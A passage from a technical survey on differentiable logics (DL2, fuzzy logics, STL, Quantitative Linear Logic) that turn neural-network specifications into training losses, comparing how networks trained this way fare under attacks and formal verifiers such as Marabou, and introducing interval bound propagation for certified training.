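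A zero loss also gives no gradient toward a network that is easier to verify. An incomplete verifier may still fail to prove m ≥ 0, and different weights might tighten its bounds. But the DL2 loss depends only on the margins at the points tested, so tighter bounds do not lower it. A developer can restore some gradient by requiring a larger margin than the property needs. With the constraint m ≥ 1, the loss at x = 1 and x = −1 is 0.5, and training raises the margin there. The extra margin needed depends on how loose the verifier's bounds are, which the loss does not include.

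## Other ways to translate logic into a loss

DL2 adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or", but other operations are possible. Logicians have studied degrees of truth for about a century, and control engineers have methods for scoring how well a robot carries out an instruction. Researchers have turned several of these systems into losses. The resulting losses differ mainly in their slopes, which determine which parts of a constraint training works on first.

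### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a truth value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). If A has the value a, "not A" has the value 1 − a. Any rule for "and" also gives a rule for "or", because "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) studies how these rules behave under gradient descent.

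The table shows four of them, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. Each pair of slopes shows how fast the value of the whole formula rises with a and with b. The slopes are calculated for the DL2 example, in which one comparison missed its threshold by 0.2 and the other by 0.6. If a truth value is 1 minus the miss, then a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. Yager's rules have a parameter r, set to 2 here.

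| Logic | A and B | A or B | Slopes, "and" | Slopes, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1−a)^r + (1−b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) | 0.32, 0.95 | 0.89, 0.45 |

Under Gödel's rules, the loss changes with only one of the two parts. With Łukasiewicz's "and", the loss (1 minus the truth value) is DL2's sum of misses capped at 1, so it is flat once the total miss reaches 1. Optimization got stuck on this expression in the earlier comparison with probabilistic soft logic.

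Łukasiewicz's "or" has a different fault. It can count a formula as completely true when both comparisons fail, as it does here because 0.8 + 0.4 is more than 1. A logic in which this can happen is unsound. Yager's "or" gives 0.89 for this pair, but it would also count the formula as completely true if both values were 0.8. Yager's rules are the same as Łukasiewicz's at r = 1 and approach Gödel's as r grows.

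The product rules need no cap. Their "or" multiplies the two misses, exactly as DL2's does, because 1 − (a + b − ab) = (1 − a)(1 − b).

### Shadow-lifting

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how a system should behave over time. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) uses it to give a simulated robot a task. At every moment in the first six seconds, the robot must reach each of two regions within the next four seconds.

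Every STL formula has a score, which can be any real number and is at least 0 when the formula holds. "Not" flips the sign, and "always" is a long "and" over moments in time. The traditional "and" takes the minimum, so the score of an "always" depends only on the worst moment. If a learning algorithm improves any other moment, the score doesn't change, which Varnai and Dimarogonas call the shadowing problem.

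They therefore want an "and" with a property they call shadow-lifting, which means that improving any one part of a conjunction improves the whole. Formally, when all the parts have the same non-zero score, the slope of the overall score with respect to each part must be positive. The minimum fails this test because raising one of two equal scores leaves the minimum unchanged.

Their own "and" is a weighted average in which the lowest score counts most. Let s be the lowest of the scores ρᵢ, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − s)/s. The value is then

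- Σ s·e^(dᵢ)·e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ) if s < 0,
- Σ ρᵢ·e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ) if s > 0,
- 0 if s = 0.

The positive parameter ν controls how close the result is to the minimum. For the common example, the scores are −0.2 and −0.6. With ν = 2, "and" gives −0.54 with slopes of −0.05 and 0.92, and "or" gives −0.21 with slopes of 1.19 and −0.05.

The negative slopes are a defect. If B stays at −0.6 while A improves from −0.6, the score of "A and B" rises to about −0.54 when A reaches −0.29, then falls back towards −0.6 as A keeps improving. Shadow-lifting allows this because its definition only concerns the case where the parts have equal scores. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any "and" with all the properties they require must behave this way. These properties include shadow-lifting, soundness, smoothness wherever one part is clearly the worst, and a result that scales in proportion to the scores.

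### Why no "and" has every desirable property

An operation is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as "A", so stating a requirement twice changes nothing. It is associative if moving the brackets doesn't change the result. No binary operation on the real numbers can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at the same time.

Varnai and Dimarogonas argue this with an example. One conjunction has parts that score 1, 1 and 1 + ε, and another has parts that score 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε. Idempotence and associativity let us merge the duplicates, which leaves 1 and 1 + ε in both cases, so the two conjunctions get the same score. But the second is better in one part and equal in the others, so shadow-lifting should give it a higher score.

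A short general proof exists if shadow-lifting means that the result strictly increases whenever either part does. Let ∘ be the operation, x and y two different numbers, and v = x ∘ y.

1. By associativity and idempotence, x ∘ v = (x ∘ x) ∘ y = x ∘ y. Since x ∘ (something) is strictly increasing, v = y.
2. In the same way, v ∘ y = x ∘ (y ∘ y) = x ∘ y, so v = x.

So x = y, which contradicts the choice of two different numbers. The weaker definition, which covers only equal scores, leads to the same conclusion if the operation is differentiable there. By Step 1, the slope c in the second part satisfies c² = c, so a positive slope must be 1. The same holds for the first part by Step 2. But idempotence requires the two slopes to add to 1, since raising both parts by the same amount must raise the result by that amount.

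Each logic has to give something up:

- Gödel's "and" is idempotent and associative but not shadow-lifting.
- The product rules and DL2 give up idempotence.
- Łukasiewicz and Yager give up idempotence and also, because of their caps, shadow-lifting.
- STL gives up associativity. With scores of −0.2, −0.6 and −0.6, it returns −0.54 if the brackets enclose the two equal scores and −0.57 if they enclose −0.2 and one of the others.

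### Quantitative Linear Logic

The newest of these systems keeps associativity and shadow-lifting, and limits how badly idempotence fails. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use values that are losses from the start, running from −∞ (completely true) to ∞ (completely false). A formula counts as true at 0 or below. For losses a and b,

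A and B = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

A or B = −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

The first expression, log-sum-exp, is common in machine learning as a smooth substitute for the maximum. To see why, take the larger loss out of the sum:

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) = max(a, b) + (1/p) log(1 + e^(−p|a − b|)).

The last term lies between 0 and (log 2)/p and is largest when a = b. So "and" is at most (log 2)/p above the maximum, and by the same argument "or" is at most (log 2)/p below the minimum. "A and A" has the loss a + (log 2)/p instead of a, so the logic, known as QLL, falls short of being idempotent by (log 2)/p.

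For losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and p = 2, "and" gives 0.79 with slopes of 0.31 and 0.69, while "or" gives 0.01 with slopes of 0.69 and 0.31. Both parts always receive some gradient, but "and" gives more to the part with the higher loss and "or" gives more to the part with the lower loss. Raising p to 10 brings "and" down to 0.602, close to the maximum of 0.6, but this more accurate approximation also brings back most of the shadowing, because the slopes become 0.02 and 0.98.

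The approximation also affects what a negative loss guarantees. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula is true exactly when its loss is at most 0, but only for p = ∞, where the rules are exactly max and min. At a finite p, a negative loss is still reliable for an "and", because the true maximum is lower than the approximation, but it isn't reliable for an "or". For example, an "or" of two failed comparisons, each with a loss of 0.2, has a loss of −0.15 at p = 2. For a single "or", the loss guarantees that one part holds only if it is at most −(log 2)/p, which is −0.35 here.

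QLL takes its name from linear logic, which treats statements as resources that cannot be freely copied and has two kinds of "and". In QLL, the second kind is plain addition. The four fuzzy logics also have a second "and", which is the minimum in each.

### Gradients after the constraint holds

On the original toy network, the DL2 loss for m ≥ 0 is zero everywhere, and its slope is zero. STL and QLL translate a comparison into a plain difference, so at the worst inputs, where the margin is 0.5, their loss is −m = −0.5, with a slope of −1 with respect to the network's constant. A training step with learning rate 0.1 therefore raises the constant from 1.5 to 1.6 and the worst margin to 0.6, and the next step raises both again.

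Like DL2, fuzzy logics provide no gradient once a constraint is fully satisfied, because a truth value cannot exceed 1. Several fuzzy implications also have zero gradient whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the premise.

The slope also matters for finding counterexamples. In the set-up of Flinkow and colleagues, the attack searches for the input with the highest logical loss. On the toy network, an attack that starts at x = 0.2 has no direction to follow because the DL2 loss is flat there. With the loss −m, which rises steadily from −1.3 at x = 0.2 to −0.5 at x = 1, the attack can follow the slope to the worst input. This objection is weaker against DL2 as Fischer and colleagues designed it, because their adversary minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which has a slope while the constraint holds.

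A drawback of a loss with no lower limit is that it never stops pushing the margin up. The slope of −m is as steep at a margin of 50 as at 0.5, whereas the slope of cross-entropy fades as the margin grows. Flinkow and colleagues say that gradients should shrink as a constraint becomes satisfied, but in QLL the slopes of the two parts of an "and" always add up to 1, so the pull shifts between them without weakening overall. In their training, a separate rule limits this pull by scaling the logical gradient to half the size of the ordinary one.

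STL can also lose its gradient if one part of a conjunction scores exactly 0. A natural way to write robustness is "the correct class scores at least as high as every class", which includes comparing the correct class with itself. That comparison always scores 0, so the whole conjunction stays at 0 when the other comparisons hold. A developer has to leave out the self-comparison.

### A common language and machine-checked proofs

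These logics are awkward to compare because their designers defined them in different languages. DL2 kept "for all" outside the logic, STL as used for learning could not quantify over inputs, and the fuzzy versions had no vectors. Ślusarz and colleagues created a common language, the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL), in which a developer writes a property once and then chooses which logic to use to translate it into a loss.

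LDL has types for real numbers, truth values, vectors of a given length and positions within them, so a type checker can reject a formula that refers to the 800th pixel of a 784-pixel image. The language represents networks as variables and includes "for all" and "there exists". In LDL, robustness for an MNIST network means that for every vector x of length 784, if each entry of x is within ε of the corresponding entry of the original image, each output must be within δ of the corresponding original output.

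Many of the first proofs about these logics were on paper, and some were wrong. In 2024 Affeldt and colleagues, including several of LDL's designers, encoded DL2, STL and the four fuzzy logics in Coq and found three kinds of problem.

- **Soundness of Yager's logic.** The earlier proof relied on analogy with the other fuzzy logics. It could not have worked, because Łukasiewicz's unsound logic is a special case of Yager's.
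- **Comparisons in fuzzy logic.** A fuzzy logic has to squeeze a comparison such as t ≤ t′ into the range from 0 to 1. The scaling had looked obviously right, so nobody had proved that the values stayed in range. Coq required a proof, which exposed errors in the definitions.
- **Shadow-lifting of STL.** Varnai and Dimarogonas had written out the case where some part is violated and stated that the other case followed the same pattern. The Coq proof covers both. It also needed L'Hôpital's rule, a standard theorem about limits of quotients, which the group had to add to the Coq library.

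STL also had no soundness proof, and one is difficult because a score of 0 counts as true. The formula "3 = 3" has a score of 0, and its negation has a score of −0, which equals 0, so both count as true. Affeldt and colleagues could prove soundness only after removing negation. QLL keeps negation but allows a formula and its negation to both hold when their scores are exactly 0.

In a 2026 follow-up, Affeldt and colleagues tested the logics against the axioms of residuated lattices, the algebraic structures that logicians use for many such logics. The key axiom ties "and" to implication by requiring that "x and y" is at most z exactly when y is at most "x implies z". The four fuzzy logics satisfy the axioms, and so does DL2 once min and max are added as connectives. STL does not satisfy them at any finite ν. The group proved that STL's "and" converges to the minimum as ν goes to infinity.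 In that limit, the axioms hold but shadow-lifting fails.

Both Coq versions dropped LDL's quantifiers to keep the problem manageable. The machine-checked results therefore cover only formulas at fixed inputs, a limitation that matters for robustness. They also cover shadow-lifting only for "and".

### Logical laws or good gradients

Logical laws matter in practice because developers should be able to rewrite a specification into an equivalent one without retuning their training. Vehicle, a programming language for specifying properties of networks, compiles a single specification into both a loss and a task for a verifier. If the logic used for the loss is not associative, moving brackets in the specification changes the loss. If it is not idempotent, repeating a clause gives it extra weight.

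In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object that DL2's theorem covers only a loss of exactly zero, so it cannot explain why a loss of 0.1 should be better than a loss of 0.5. In their version of QLL, each proof has a degree of validity. They prove that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which a formula holds in a theory built for the verification problem, which gives every value of the loss a logical meaning. However, the theorem covers only formulas without quantifiers, and a degree of validity is still not the yes-or-no answer that a verifier gives.

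The opposing argument is that training uses only the gradients of the loss. Van Krieken and colleagues found that many well-known fuzzy operators work poorly with gradient descent, and their largest improvements came from combinations of operators that break the usual logical laws. They look closely at implications, where the gradients for the premise and the conclusion can differ greatly in size.

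One of their examples suggests that more gradient is not always better, though. The rule is that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. A network assigns 0.9 to one object being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it, but only 0.5 to the second object being a cushion and 0.1 to it being an armrest. The sensible correction is to raise "cushion", and Gödel's rules change only that. The product rules, with "if A then C" translated as 1 − a + ac, raise "cushion" with a slope of 0.77 and "armrest" with 0.43, but they also lower "chair" (−0.43) and "part of" (−0.41), which were probably right.

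QLL reduces the conflict by keeping most of the laws while still giving every part a gradient. It is harder to tell whether the laws themselves improve training, because QLL differs from DL2 in its range of values as well as its algebra. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of the range from the effect of approximating min and max.

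## Do networks trained on logical losses pass a verifier?

The results so far for logical losses come from attacks or from checking a formula at individual inputs. A few experiments have run a verifier on the trained networks, and their figures are much lower, especially for DL2.

### Three tests of a constraint

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, separate three measures of how well a network satisfies a constraint:

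- **Constraint accuracy** is the share of random points in the input region that satisfy it.
- **Constraint security** is the share of images for which an attack finds no violation.
- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of images for which the constraint holds over the whole region, as established by a verifier.

They note that the DL2 paper's "constraint accuracy" is what they call constraint security, which supports the guess that the DL2 figures came from an attack.

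Random testing is nearly useless here because counterexamples can fill a tiny part of a region with hundreds of dimensions. In the 2026 QLL experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, an ordinarily trained MNIST network classified 94.0% of random points correctly at ε = 0.2, but the verifier found a counterexample near every image it checked.

### Training for one kind of robustness and testing another

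Casadio and colleagues give names to four versions of robustness, each of which must hold for every x′ in the ε-ball around an image x:

- **Classification robustness:** the correct class has the highest score.
- **Strong classification robustness:** the output for the correct class stays above a threshold, such as DL2's 0.52.
- **Standard robustness:** the output moves by at most δ.
- **Lipschitz robustness:** the output moves by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

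Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, since x′ is always within ε of x. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and the threshold is above 0.5. But standard robustness and classification robustness don't imply each other. If the probability of the correct class falls from 51% to 49%, the output has barely changed but the classification may flip. If it rises from 51% to 91%, the output has changed a lot but the classification stays the same.

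Casadio and colleagues trained small networks using DL2 to translate three of these constraints into losses, with ε = 0.1. They then ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on 200 test images each from Fashion-MNIST and a reduced set of German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST: classification | Fashion-MNIST: standard | Traffic signs: classification | Traffic signs: standard |
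|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Training for standard robustness improved standard robustness but had almost no effect on classification robustness. Training for strong classification robustness hardly improved either. Strong classification robustness should imply classification robustness, but only when the outputs sum to 1. Marabou couldn't handle softmax, so these networks output raw scores limited to the range from −100 to 100, where one class could score above 0.52 and another could still score higher.

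The Lipschitz row is the most encouraging, and Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for a stronger property than the one to be verified. But it is hard to tell from their settings why this worked. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz constraint allows the output to move by at most 1, whereas their standard constraint allowed 10, so some or all of the benefit may come from the tighter limit. None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness itself on any image, and the paper describes that property as not yet feasible for verifiers like Marabou to check.

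### Boxes in place of ε-balls

An ε-ball allows every input to change by up to the same amount. That makes sense for pixels but not for a controller whose inputs are speeds, angles and positions. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets a developer set separate lower and upper limits for each input, which makes the region a box. The condition on the output can be any formula that one of the differentiable logics can translate.

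In an experiment on MNIST with standard robustness, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, DL2 raised the share of images that survived the attack from 0.49% to 92.38%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. A fuzzy logic reached almost the same share, 92.18%, but its clean accuracy fell to 86.27%. Standard robustness does not depend on the correct label, so a network that gives every image the same output satisfies it perfectly, and only the ordinary loss steers training away from such a network.

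Their other network controls a small gliding drone modelled on the seed of the Javan cucumber. It takes six measurements as input, including speed, pitch and position, and shifts the drone's centre of mass so that it descends along the line y = −x. One property requires the drone to pitch down whenever it is far above the line. DL2 raised the share of inputs that survived the attack on this property from 34.38% to 98.44%. On two other properties, the share rose from 0% to 95.31%. On Lipschitz robustness, DL2 raised it from 0% to 71.88%, but fuzzy logic did better, with 93.75%.

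The controller also became less accurate with DL2. Its typical error rose from about 3% of the output's range to between 6% and 15%, depending on the property.

Neither experiment used a verifier, and the 2025 framework paper says that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees". The drone's training constraint has a further problem. "Far above the line" relates the drone's height to its horizontal position, and a box can't express a relation between two inputs. The constraint therefore compares the height of x with the horizontal position of a fixed training point. As written, it doesn't limit the horizontal position of x, so the box can include places far below the line, where pitching down is the wrong action.

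### What a verifier could prove about the drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, ran Marabou on controllers for this drone, using the original relation between height and horizontal position. They looked for the smallest distance from the line at which Marabou could prove that the controller always steers back towards it. They had trained the logical-loss networks for a distance of 2.

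For a drone above the line, the proof succeeded from a distance of 46 for the ordinary network, 30 for the networks trained with DL2 and with a form of adversarial training, and 27 for the network trained with Gödel logic. For a drone below the line, it succeeded from a distance of 42 for every network. Kessler and colleagues say that regions this wide are useless in practice.

The figures are probably even worse than they look. The 2025 framework paper lists horizontal positions from 0.48 to 41.71 metres and heights from −41.68 to 4.20 metres. Within these limits, the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it. At distances of 46 metres above and 42 metres below, no inputs are left to check, so the property holds trivially. If the verification used the same limits, Marabou proved nothing useful about the ordinary network above the line, or about any network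 below it. Training did help above the line, but only for a drone at least 27 metres off course.

Kessler and colleagues caution that they didn't fully investigate the effect of logical losses, partly because the networks differed in structure and partly because of unresolved problems with Marabou.

### Specify, train, verify, retrain

The drone example shows how easily the property used in training can differ from the one a verifier checks. Developers often write the two separately, in different formats, and mistakes in a long verifier file are hard to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard input format for verifiers.

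The specification language Vehicle avoids this by compiling both the loss and the verifier's task from one text. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, also let it produce a statement that a proof assistant can use in a larger proof. Having a single specification supports what Casadio and colleagues call the continuous verification cycle:

1. Write down the property.
2. Train the network with a loss derived from it.
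3. Run the verifier on the trained network.
4. If the proof fails, change the training and return to step 2.

For step 4, a counterexample from a failed proof shows that the network is wrong somewhere, while a timeout doesn't show whether it is wrong or just hard to verify. Since verification is slow, Casadio and colleagues suggest using attacks to tune the training between proofs.

Vehicle also deals with what Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Engineers write requirements in metres, but networks usually take inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a cross-wind that changes by at most 1 per time step and a position sensor that is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. The property is

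if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

This keeps the car on the road. If the car kept drifting at the same rate, its next position would be 2x − y, and the controller adds c to that. Sensor errors can shift the result by up to 0.75 metres (twice 0.25 for x, plus 0.25 for y), and the wind can shift it by up to 1. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre. A car on the road also gives a reading of at most 3.25, so the property applies again at the next step.

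Daggitt and colleagues proved the argument about the car in Agda, a proof assistant, and left only the inequality about the network to a verifier. A reading of 3.25 metres enters the network as about 0.906, and Vehicle handles the conversion. The problem is tiny, but the result is a proof about the car, which is what an engineer wants.

### Verifying networks trained with QLL

Flinkow and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison in 2026. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of 340 photographs of dice, in which the network has to recognise the three visible faces. Their main results cover four constraints:

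- **Strong classification robustness:** the logit of the correct class is at least a fixed threshold, 0.7 on MNIST.
- **Classification robustness:** the logit of the correct class is the highest.
- **Clothing/footwear:** an item of clothing scores higher in its own class than in any footwear class, and vice versa.
- **Exactly-one:** for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network predicts exactly one.

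They trained each network five times with different random seeds, attacked it in two ways, and ran Marabou through Vehicle on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. One attack maximised the loss of the logic used in training, and the other maximised QLL's loss for every network.

The table shows average percentages. STL uses ν = 5 and QLL uses p = 5. The last column is 100 minus the verified and undecided percentages, so it gives the share of images for which Marabou found a counterexample.

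| Constraint | Training | Clean accuracy | Survives own attack | Survives QLL attack | Verified | Undecided | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary | 97.6 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 83.8 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 46.6 |
| | STL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| | QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
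| Classification, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Ordinary | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 63.2 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 96.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 79.2 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 32.4 |
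| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| Exactly-one, dice, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary | 83.8 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 88.2 |
| | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| | STL | 82.9 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 85.0 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 79.4 |

The DL2 network for strong classification robustness survived every attack based on its own loss, but Marabou could verify only 24.2% of the images. Another 46.6% have a real counterexample that the attack missed. The rest were undecided, so more time could raise the verified share to 53.4% at most. On classification robustness, the verified share would be between 10.4% and 36.8% for DL2 and between 46.0% and 76.0% for QLL, so on average QLL would stay ahead however the undecided cases turned out.

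Even with QLL, the best of the logics, only 14.7% of the dice images were verified, and DL2 did no better than ordinary training.

### How the attack missed the counterexamples

The DL2 loss is flat wherever the constraint holds, so an attack that relies on it can get stuck at its starting point. QLL's loss has a slope there. On the networks trained for strong classification robustness, the attack using QLL's loss found counterexamples for 37.3% of the images on which the DL2 attack had found none. Gödel logic is the extreme case. On classification robustness, networks trained with it withstood 94.7% of attacks that used the Gödel loss but 0.3% of those that used QLL's.

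This affects training as well as testing, because training uses the same kind of search. If the search rarely finds counterexamples, training has little chance to correct them. The problem also makes the experiments somewhat unfair to DL2, whose original adversary uses the negated constraint and doesn't get stuck in this way. The 92.38% on MNIST in the 2025 framework may be too high for the same reason, if its attack used the DL2 loss.

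Networks trained with DL2 pass verification much more often in smaller regions. When Flinkow and colleagues halved ε for verification, the verified share for strong classification robustness on MNIST rose from 24.2% to 95.6%. A developer who needs a proof at ε = 0.05 could therefore train at 0.1. This was less reliable for ordinary classification robustness, where DL2's verified share was only 38.6% at half the radius.

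### How much of the improvement comes from the logic

The 93.4% for strong classification robustness is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the constraint only sets a minimum for one logit. As Flinkow and colleagues point out, this doesn't prevent the label from changing. A network can also satisfy the constraint easily. Adding 10 to all ten logits changes neither the predictions nor the cross-entropy, but it raises the correct class's logit well above 0.7. The STL and QLL losses keep pushing the logit up after the constraint holds, while DL2's stops. This probably explains much of the gap between them and DL2, and why the 93.4% came with almost no loss of accuracy. STL and QLL give identical results here because the constraint is a single comparison, which they translate in the same way.

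Classification robustness is the more meaningful test, but its results vary widely between seeds. DL2's verified share averaged 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. That is close to the largest spread possible for five percentages with that average, and is consistent with one network at about 49% and four at about 1%. QLL's share averaged 46.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. The difference between the averages is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is decent evidence that QLL is better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. QLL also did better on Fashion-MNIST, with 23.2% verified compared with none for DL2.

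The formula for classification robustness compares the correct class c with every class, including c itself. With p = 1, QLL turns this into exactly the cross-entropy loss, log Σ e^(yᵢ − y_c), where yᵢ is the logit of class i. With p = 5, the loss is the cross-entropy computed on logits multiplied by 5, with the result divided by 5. Minimising this loss at the worst input an attack finds is therefore a form of adversarial training. Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with ordinary training and with other logics, but not with standard adversarial training, so it isn't clear that the logic adds anything for this property.

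The clothing/footwear constraint is better evidence for QLL because it isn't just standard robustness in another notation. The paper's introduction reports 97.4% verified and its main table 87.2%. Both figures are correct, but the first is for p = 1, the best of four settings, which appears only in the appendix, and the second is for p = 5. The choice of figure makes little difference to the comparison, since DL2 reached 31.0% and STL at most 28.4%. However, the better result at p = 1 is some evidence against the hypothesis that QLL works well because its operations approximate min and max, since p = 1 gives the roughest approximation of the four.

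QLL isn't clearly ahead on every constraint, either. On a fifth, which only forbids predicting two opposite faces of a die at once, the verified rate was 82.9% with QLL's best setting and 82.4% with STL's.

The weight of the logical loss could also matter. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tried 15 weights for each logic and found that a poor choice could make a weak logic look better than a strong one. The 2026 experiments set the weight by the same automatic rule for every logic, which is fair, but some logics might have done better with their own tuning.

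### From a low loss to a proof

All these networks are small. Those for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. Flinkow and colleagues kept them compact to make verification with Marabou feasible. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training. The researchers describe the experiments as purely demonstrative and say that the models, data sets and constraints are too simple to reflect real applications.

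Training with logical losses also provides no bound that links the final value of the loss to whether the constraint holds over the region. A developer can't conclude from a loss of −2, say, that a proof will succeed, so each cycle of training and verification needs a full run of the verifier. Training with bounds addresses this by computing the loss over the whole region instead of only at the points an attack reaches.

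## Interval bound propagation: training on a provable worst case

In 2018 two groups trained networks with a verifier inside the loss. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev built DiffAI, which passes the whole input region through the network as a simple geometric shape that contains every output the network can give for that region. DiffAI offered several shapes, from boxes to zonotopes. Zonotopes usually follow the true set of outputs more closely than boxes but take longer to compute. Later that year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used only boxes. With a different loss and a careful training schedule, their interval bound propagation (IBP) beat more sophisticated methods on most of the benchmarks they tried. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified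 Training*, report that the leading methods still rely on IBP.

### Passing a box through the network

IBP gives every neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u. It is convenient to store these as a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. For an ε-ball, the centre is the original image and every pixel has radius ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them to

centre: Wμ + b,  radius: |W|r,

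where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction does most harm. If a neuron computes 2p − 3q and both p and q have radius 0.1, the neuron has radius 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

ReLU is even simpler. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the new limits are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

On the toy network, with margin m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and x between −1 and 1, the calculation goes as follows:

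1. The input has centre 0 and radius 1.
2. The first layer computes x and −x, which both have centre 0 and radius 1, so both lie in [−1, 1].
3. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5.
4. The output has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

IBP therefore bounds m between −0.5 and 1.5. The upper bound is exact, but the true minimum is 0.5, so IBP fails to prove the property even though it holds. A margin of −0.5 would require both hidden neurons to output 1, which is possible only if x is 1 and −1 at the same time. IBP does not rule this out because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x.

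### From bounds to a verified loss

Gowal and colleagues compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss on worst-case logits, in which the correct class takes its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. They subtract the logits before bounding them, which makes the bounds tighter. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 1, and the last layer computes h + 1 for "dog" and h for "cat". Separate bounds show that "dog" is at least 1 and "cat" is at most 1, which proves only that the margin is at least 0. Subtracting first cancels h and gives the exact margin, 1. Gowal and colleagues found that subtracting first gave a small but consistent improvement.

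IBP is sound, so the verified loss is never below the worst-case loss. The first box contains the whole input region. If a box contains everything a layer can receive, the next box contains everything the layer can produce, because both rules allow for every combination of values inside the box. By induction, the final lower limits are no higher than the true differences between logits for any image in the region. On the toy network, the verified loss is log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.97, about twice the worst-case loss of 0.47.

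Calculating the provable bound takes about as much computation as two extra forward passes. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven attack steps.

### What the gradient changes

To see what training does with this loss, give the toy network adjustable weights:

m = c − v₁ReLU(w₁x) − v₂ReLU(−w₂x),

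with c = 1.5 and all four weights equal to 1. IBP's lower bound is then c − v₁w₁ − v₂w₂. The gradient raises c and lowers every weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes c to 1.56 and the weights to 0.94, which lifts the bound from −0.5 to −0.20. The second step changes them to 1.62 and 0.89, and the bound becomes 0.05. IBP can now prove the property.

An attack that found the worst input, x = 1, would have given no gradient to v₂ or w₂ because the second neuron outputs zero there. IBP adjusts both neurons in the same step because it assumes both take their worst-case values. DL2's loss would have changed nothing because the property already held.

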